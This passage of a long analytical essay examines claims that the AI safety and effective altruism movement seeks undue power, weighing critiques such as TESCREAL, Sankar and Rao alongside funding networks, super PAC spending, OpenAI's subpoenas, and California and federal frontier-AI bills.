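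- favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from release
- recruiting high school and college students

Ngo did not think seeking power was necessarily selfish or even mistaken, since nobody can get anything done without some of it. But he thought the movement sought power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members tend to judge actions by their consequences and power is useful for almost any goal. He also thought it did so because they feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late, and because they concentrate on winning over elites.

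Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone wants a government job in order to prevent a catastrophe or just wants the job, because both kinds of people will apply for the same posts and give the same reasons. Ngo therefore thought it sensible for outsiders to look at how a policy changes the balance of power, since people often invent arguments to justify taking power. He listed several kinds of backlash that had already begun, including criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and the rise of an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI. He expected power struggles to grow as AI became more important, and to attract people who were extremely good at winning them. The White House's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 fits this prediction well, although an administration opposed to AI regulation might have attacked its advocates however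 they behaved.

Ngo's first remedy was to focus on legitimacy by informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated. His second was to focus on competence, because he thought it would matter less over time whether decision-makers already worried about AI risk, and more whether they could respond sensibly in a crisis. He later added that people should stop thinking it was their job to *ensure* that AI went well. He argued that someone who believes this will be tempted to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and will worry more and seek still more control when the attempt backfires.

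One reader replied that the movement could instead get better at winning power struggles. The reader admitted that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to at least some degree. This is roughly what the critics suspect. Another reader argued that people who dismiss AI risk probably lack an important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but said that people who take the risk seriously typically lack a different kind, because those who are good at abstract ideas are often bad at handling complex, fast-moving situations.

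Ngo gave no measurements to support his comparison with other advocacy groups. Brennan, answering a different critic, notes that all social movements raise money, approach officials and try to persuade influential people. This is a good reply to about half of Ngo's list. It is less convincing for trying to control the values of AI systems that millions of people will use, or to decide which research the public may see, since a campaign against malaria, for example, seeks nothing comparable. Ngo also said that AI companies were strongly power-seeking, and that this had already made the public sceptical and hostile.

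### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four involve hopes of radically enhancing humans, creating superhuman minds or settling space. Rationalism here means a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argued that the people pursuing AGI centralise power while using talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested, instead of AGI.

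Many of the connections are easy to check. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a conversation with Gebru, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and whose institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Early transhumanists did include eugenicists. Modern transhumanists generally favour individual choice about enhancement, but Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. Torres may be right about that, but shared offices show only that people knew each other, and the origins of an idea don't show what its present supporters intend to do with AI.

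The acronym TESCREAL also covers people who want opposite things. Gebru and Torres include both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. Torres's answer, quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, is that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical". Brennan agrees that they share assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting, but complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. Globaia's summary of the paper for general readers notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies accepts every view. A critic can fairly use TESCREAL to describe a conversation, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person wants to seize power, speed AI up or ban it.

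Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, stretches the category further, to an "AI cult" whose billionaire members are carrying out a "coup from above". Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk. The cult's members supposedly believe they must develop superhuman AI as fast as possible, which would exclude much of the safety movement.

In Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on eugenics, Torres asks what people would rule out if their aim were to secure a near-perfect future for trillions. By this reasoning, a large enough benefit outweighs any ordinary scruple. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a billion deaths is a real example, though he was also trying to save people already alive. Brennan replies that rationalists and effective altruists routinely refuse to follow such arguments to the end, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Human reason is fallible,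 so someone who concludes that an atrocity is justified has probably made a mistake. But Brennan concedes that people find it hard to give a principle for where they get off. Outsiders therefore have to trust their restraint, though it may be quite reliable.

Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce it without some threat of military action. Almost any serious plan to stop a technology involves coercion, so the critics' objection has to be about who does the coercing and who can overrule them.

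Torres's later writing mixes evidence with abuse. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls EA a "dangerous cult" and quotes a colleague who called it the devil. The essay also makes factual claims, including that the philosopher William MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder now in prison for fraud, to earn money to give away, and that an EA organisation secretly bought an $18.5 million estate near Oxford. These claims bear on the judgment and candour of EA's leaders. The only claim in the essay's opening pages that has much to do with control is that MacAskill tried to persuade Musk to buy Twitter with Bankman-Fried. That would have given a donor close to the movement a share in a major public forum, although buying a company at an agreed price is lawful.

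Critics who focus on AI ethics can make their case without this sort of language. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the only focus of policy.

### Lenin's vanguard and Rao's "EA formation"

Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, called effective altruists who warn of AI doom "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Shyam Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the US military. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that workers would not come to revolutionary politics on their own and needed a party of professional revolutionaries to lead them. According to Sankar, effective altruists likewise say they should chart the future of AI and everyone else should comply.

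Part of the comparison with Lenin's party is accurate. The developer in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay would act on an understanding of the future that most people lack, without asking their permission. But Lenin's party banned internal factions in 1921, whereas Critch attacked Yudkowsky's plan in public and Yudkowsky argued back in the comments. Ngo told the movement to give up the attitude that Sankar attributes to it. Sankar also writes that the only thing these institutions agree on about the future is that "you should not be in control of it". This misdescribes the halt that Yudkowsky wants, because a treaty negotiated by elected governments would give voters more say over AI than they have when companies decide alone.

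Williams (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that EA is too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Sankar and Williams could both be right about different effective altruists, but probably not about the movement as a whole.

The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has had friends in the rationalist community for almost 20 years, makes a more careful version of the ideology charge. *EA Safety* (Rao 2026) describes an "EA formation" that extends through philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. Rao does not think its aims are generally malign, but objects that its members combine very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on the conclusions. In Rao's view, they are good at expressing doubt within a model, for instance by saying 60% instead of 80%, but bad at doubting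 the model itself. A forecast can look modest while its author takes for granted what is valuable, which futures matter and who is entitled to set priorities. Rao concludes that the formation's growing power needs checks and balances.

Rao's argument requires no conspiracy or bad faith, which makes it harder to dismiss than Sankar's. Bostrom's paper fits it fairly well. He weighed surveillance against catastrophe carefully, but his hypothesis did not depend on whether whoever imposed the surveillance was legitimate, and he treated that as a separate matter. Ngo's essay is evidence against Rao, since Ngo questioned whether the movement was entitled to manage the future and some of its members engaged seriously with him. Rao's category is also so loose that evidence can hardly count against it. It includes anyone shaped by the movement's ideas, and Rao dismisses arguments about membership as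 "scholastic". That is reasonable in an essay about a style of thought, but anyone accusing a particular organisation needs to establish who belongs to it.

### From writings to conduct

AI safety writers have not consistently left the large decisions to public institutions. If they had, the ideology charge would have failed. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known members of the movement, recommended unaccountable power in 2022 when he argued that a developer should take a step that nobody else could stop. Bostrom contemplated such power when he considered a world order that might rest on one superpower's force.

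These writings do not show that any organisation acts on the ideas in them. Yudkowsky does not run a frontier lab, and by 2023 he wanted governments to restrain all of them. Critch's impression that no successful lab was planning a pivotal act is some evidence that none did, but it is one insider's view from 2022, and a lab with such a plan would have good reason to hide it. Because the movement argues in public, it is also easy to quote against itself. Companies and officials who say less about how they would use very powerful AI may have worse intentions. To show that an organisation acts on its members' most alarming ideas, a critic would need evidence from its spending, hiring and board decisions.

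## Money and staff: who funds the movement and its accusers

AI safety work has depended heavily on one fortune for most of the past decade. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gives away. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at $336 million. Critics are right that this is enough to shape a small field. Those who make the network charge go further, alleging that the same money steers companies and governments.

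### The OpenAI grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting influence over the lab. It wrote on its public grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and that Karnofsky would help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

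On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

The grant does fairly well on the three tests of legitimacy. OpenAI's directors had the authority to appoint another director, the terms were public, and the rest of the board could outvote one member. The personal ties were uncomfortably close, but the funder disclosed them at the time. This assessment does not cover how later directors with EA ties used their seats in 2023.

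Politico traced more of these ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and by 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Moskovitz also had ties to Sam Altman, who led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. That is a good answer to the suspicion that he wants to enrich himself, but he still has a conflict of interest, because a more valuable Anthropic means more money for the causes he cares about.

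### How an outside donor pays for a congressional aide

Most of Politico's article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. By October 2023, more than a dozen were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licences for advanced AI and had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

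Horizon selects and trains fellows and introduces them to government offices and think tanks. An office that likes a candidate takes that person on, usually for a year or two. Horizon pays the salary, which a 1970 law allows, and the office assigns the work. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar account of its fellow. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not send fellows to particular congressional offices.

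In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the language. The claim not to direct the fellows is only a partial defence, because an organisation can get the staff it wants by choosing people who already agree with it.

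Fellowships of this kind are much older than the AI safety movement. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and professional societies of physicists, chemists and engineers pay for many of them. TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. If paying staff from outside corrupts the writing of AI law, money from AI companies should cause at least as much concern as money from a philanthropist worried about AI.

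Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, proposed a rule that would cover all of them: fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. The rule is principled, but under it a physics society could hardly send a physicist to work on research budgets, and Congress would lose expertise that it badly lacks. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted only full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought that using Horizon as an intermediary suggested an attempt to mask their ties to the funder. Skaggs's demand seems better. Horizon did list its fellows on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

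### RAND and the problem of showing influence

The think tanks received far more money than the fellows. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In April and May 2023, it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in the company.

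In the same month as the first RAND grant, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final. Drafts often circulate privately in Washington, but this one could already influence legislation while the public had no chance to object to it. The email is better evidence for the network charge than any of the grants, because it records something a person in the network did.

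It doesn't show that the plan changed anything. Alstott may have believed in licensing before Open Philanthropy funded RAND, and Congress has not enacted a licensing scheme. Despite Anthropic's close ties to Open Philanthropy, its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he was against licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

The same difficulty affects almost all evidence about networks. Suppose a researcher found that senators with Horizon fellows sponsored more AI bills than other senators. The fellows might have persuaded them, but senators who are already keen on AI legislation are also the ones who ask for an AI fellow. To tell which explanation was right, the researcher would need to know what each senator intended before the fellow arrived, or to find a draft that changed after the fellow worked on it and a witness who could say why. Charts of grants and job histories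 can show that a funded person had an opportunity to change a decision, but not that the decision would otherwise have been different. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, so the public cannot establish that the fellow had even that opportunity.

RAND's work on President Biden's executive order on AI comes closest to filling the gap. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and RAND confirmed that Alstott and others took part. This goes well beyond opportunity, although Biden's officials had asked for help and made the final decisions. Other advisers would presumably have recommended something similar. The order was also easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

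Among critics on the left, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading labs. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller developers. Neither claim is really about the network, and Raji's would matter just as much if the experts had funded themselves.

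### The groups that the money supports now

Safety funders now pay for public campaigning as well as research. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article from the right, attacks Humans First, which presents itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. According to the article, two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without advertising their day jobs, and the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. If so, conservatives who came to a town hall meeting had reason to want to know. The article is less persuasive when it calls the whole movement fake, since it concedes that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration, may have come to distrust AI sincerely and for their own reasons. It also gives no evidence for its claim that the real aim is censorship.

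Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a nearly opposite complaint from the left, that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Both complaints could be true, since a movement can spend most of its money on itself and some on winning over outsiders. But money that stays inside the movement buys little influence over anyone else. It is more likely to make the movement's researchers agree with one another more than the evidence warrants.

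### What Anthropic's flotation changes

Moskovitz's fortune may soon look modest beside the money pledged by Anthropic's founders. The company went public on 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). One per cent of that would be more than three times the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributes to Open Philanthropy. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund.

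Little of this money has reached anyone yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In October, before the flotation, Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Canelakes (2026) adds in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic will match employees' gifts up to three to one, and that the size of all this giving depends on the share price. The founders haven't promised the money to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive much of it.

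Torres expects the flotation to bring "billions and billions of dollars" to EA and treats this as alarming in itself. Some effective altruists worry more specifically that Anthropic's shareholders will become the main funders of the groups that are supposed to watch Anthropic. The money could influence those groups without anyone threatening them, because a donor who has spent five years at the company will probably find its view of safety sensible and give to people who share it. A group that campaigns for a legal halt to Anthropic's research is asking these donors to fund work that would lower the value of the shares they give away. Some will fund it anyway, but a cautious director would not rely on their money.

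This could become the best evidence yet for a version of the network charge, though the charge would be that a company had captured its critics, not that the movement had captured the government. This should be checkable within a few years. The worry will have been justified if groups that want binding limits on the labs grow much more slowly than groups whose work the labs can adopt voluntarily, and if Anthropic money accounts for the difference.

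### The accusers' money

Several of the movement's accusers have spent heavily on politics themselves. Much of their money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First formed in response and wants stronger safeguards.

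| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $20 million |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
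| What it does not disclose | Donors to its nonprofit arm | Donors to the nonprofit that finances its super PACs |

The fundraising totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which report the networks' own announcements. Official filings show a lower figure for Leading the Future. Molly White's publication Citation Needed counts $80.8 million raised by the group's super PACs. The rest may have gone to its nonprofit arm, or donors may have promised it and never paid. Brockman, for one, told staff he had no plans to make a second $25 million gift because the matter had become a distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

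Neither network is very open about its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the safety side for passing its election money through a nonprofit that need not name its donors, and noted that Leading the Future relies less on its own nonprofit. Safety advocates who want AI companies to be more transparent are badly placed to defend that secrecy. Birnbaum's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had complained to the Federal Election Commission about two of Leading the Future's super PACs. The complaint said they had sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, which concealed who finally received it.

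In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic with OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors of more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the 2026 elections. Including Anthropic seems fair from the point of view of a voter who can afford to give $50. Anthropic's staff also gave much of the $3.4 million that one Public First super PAC raised between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

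In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported about $24 million of lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta lobbies on much besides AI, and the two labs have since expanded in Washington, but the figures give some idea of who had the larger presence there when critics were writing that a safety network had taken over the city.

### What the election money bought

The money bought little. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. More than a quarter went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, was running for Congress. Public First outspent Leading the Future there by nearly two to one, but Bores lost. His defeat was not much of a victory for Leading the Future, because the winner,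 Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive November race was the $4.8 million its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 on the primary campaign of a Republican in Alabama, who lost the general election.

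Either side could make its record look better by counting safe seats. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, illustrates this with figures from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and its spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. The poor results in close races suggest that neither network can simply choose who sits in Congress, though the money may still have influence if members are grateful for donations and more willing to listen to the donors.

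### When the accuser has a stake

Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Sankar's employer, Palantir, sells AI software to the government. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. The White House had given him waivers to work on matters that could affect his holdings.

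These interests give people a reason to check the accusers' claims rather than take their word, but they don't make the accusers wrong. Whether Horizon's fellows took orders from Open Philanthropy depends on facts about Horizon, whatever the accusers stand to gain. Interested parties are often the only ones with a motive to pay for an investigation.

The movement's critics also have to accept that financial ties do not refute an argument. If Sacks's investments do not refute his argument, then Dario Amodei's shares in Anthropic do not refute his, and a grant from Moskovitz does not refute a RAND report. Both sides should disclose these ties to the public so that readers know which claims to check most carefully.

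### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who was funding its critics by sending subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a rival, was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. Several nonprofits opposed the same plan, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were backing some of them.

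One was Encode, a small group that had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and was also campaigning for an AI safety bill in California. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve the papers. OpenAI wanted to know about any links with Musk, and it also wanted Calvin's private messages about the California bill, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

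Calvin and Johnston said that Musk did not fund them, and OpenAI produced no evidence to the contrary in the public argument that followed. The Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, had openly accepted $10 million from Musk in 2015, a decade before the subpoenas and well before he founded a competing lab. Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over its private messages and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

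OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas. He argued that Encode had chosen to support one side of a lawsuit, so the other side could reasonably ask who was funding it. He had a point about the funding, because courts allow each side to look for evidence and a hidden payment from Musk would have been relevant. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's conversations with legislators about a bill to find out whether Musk had given the nonprofit money. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Johnston said that his group then had trouble buying insurance, which can silence a small organisation.

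OpenAI had the legal authority to send the subpoenas, and the recipients could object to a judge. But objecting costs money, and OpenAI had far more of it than they did. The episode also shows a danger of network charges in general. OpenAI began with a reasonable question about funding, then treated its suspicion as a reason to demand a record of whom its critics had been talking to.

### Does the network act as one bloc?

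Sankar describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" that finance a struggle over who controls the future. They do overlap, but if the institutions were acting together, one would expect them to protect Anthropic, which employs many of the movement's members and may soon supply much of its money. Several prominent people and groups in the movement did the opposite in the weeks around the flotation.

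On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. For years, many effective altruists had taken jobs at the labs because they believed careful people should work there. Bengio told them to leave, advice that anyone who wanted the movement to control the labs from within would hardly welcome.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.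 The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

The Dossier presents this same center as an arm of Moskovitz's network. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his foundation has given the center millions of dollars. If he directed the organisations he funds, one of them would presumably not have attacked Anthropic just before the largest flotation on record.

Williams published his argument that EA is too close to the AI industry to restrain it on the day of the flotation, and he wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. If he is right, the danger is that the movement's ties to the labs make it too weak to control anyone. His essay is not entirely independent of the statement, because it appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety supports. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a token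 salary. A critic could use these facts to draw a network chart centered on Musk, which would be about as good evidence as the charts centered on Moskovitz.

These disputes rule out central control of the whole movement, but not cooperation on narrower goals. People who disagree bitterly about Anthropic can still support the same bill, share a lobbyist or avoid criticising a common donor, and some surely do. To show coordination, an accuser would do better to look for messages in which the members of one campaign agreed on what to do.

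## The legislative record: which laws were sought and whom they would favour

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Washington have written laws and bills for frontier AI, so the capture charge can now be checked against a record. Most of the largest labs opposed the strictest state bill, which did not apply to small developers, and later tolerated milder ones. If they had wanted safety law as a barrier to competitors, one would expect them to have backed bills that burdened small developers or required a licence.

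### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

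SB 1047's sponsors were advocacy groups, not labs. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode). OpenAI, Google, Meta and trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned a competing lab, supported it. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, complains in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that much of the industry fought even this narrow bill as hard as it could.

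Parts of the June draft would have been odd requests from a company that wanted protection from competitors. Anyone selling access to a covered model would have had to publish uniform prices, and the state would have planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

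Over the summer, legislators loosened some parts of the bill and tightened others. They dropped a proposed state Frontier Model Division and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Both changes helped the labs. But legislators also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026. Companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) would no longer take on a developer's duties for the resulting model, which mostly helped smaller companies.

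Anthropic had helped influence the revisions, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Helping soften a bill and then giving it lukewarm support looks more like weakening a rule than creating a barrier to competitors. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

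### From liability to disclosure

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that, after the veto, state bills in California, New York and Michigan moved away from liability and towards transparency. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on powerful new models before deploying them. These developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.

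The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of annual sales, so embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped that requirement, which suited every large lab, regardless of who asked for the change.

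The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support for the signed version. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to the super PAC network that attacked Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

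### Pre-emption and the federal bills

Most of the companies would prefer Congress to override state laws, which is called pre-emption. They have a respectable argument, because each additional set of rules adds a fixed cost, and fixed costs are hardest on small companies. But in 2025 supporters of pre-emption tried to remove state rules without replacing them. They added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. When it seemed likely to break the rules on what a budget bill may contain, senators rewrote it as a condition of federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year the administration and its allies tried again, through the annual defence bill and an executive order that Trump signed in December.

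In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and, in exchange, overridden much state law on the same subjects. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers, but not laws of general application.

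Safety advocates disliked the trade. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed pre-emption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but net-negative as written. The labs say they want a single federal rule, so if these advocates were fronts for the labs, they would presumably have accepted the trade.

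Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its authors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the speed. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explained that the July version would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. Capitol Releases quoted supporters including Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants a competitive market of independent verifiers. Mandatory audits create business for auditors, so labs are not the only organizations that might support regulation out of financial interest.

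Transformer reported in December 2026 that Congress was considering three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalties and powers | Support and opposition | Who would bear the cost |
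|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, testing, shutdown ability, yearly audit | In the June draft, up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | For: safety groups, Musk, Anthropic with reservations. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta, trade groups | The largest labs; perhaps users of open models |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation | For: Anthropic. Against: trade groups | The largest labs, especially any that do not already publish |
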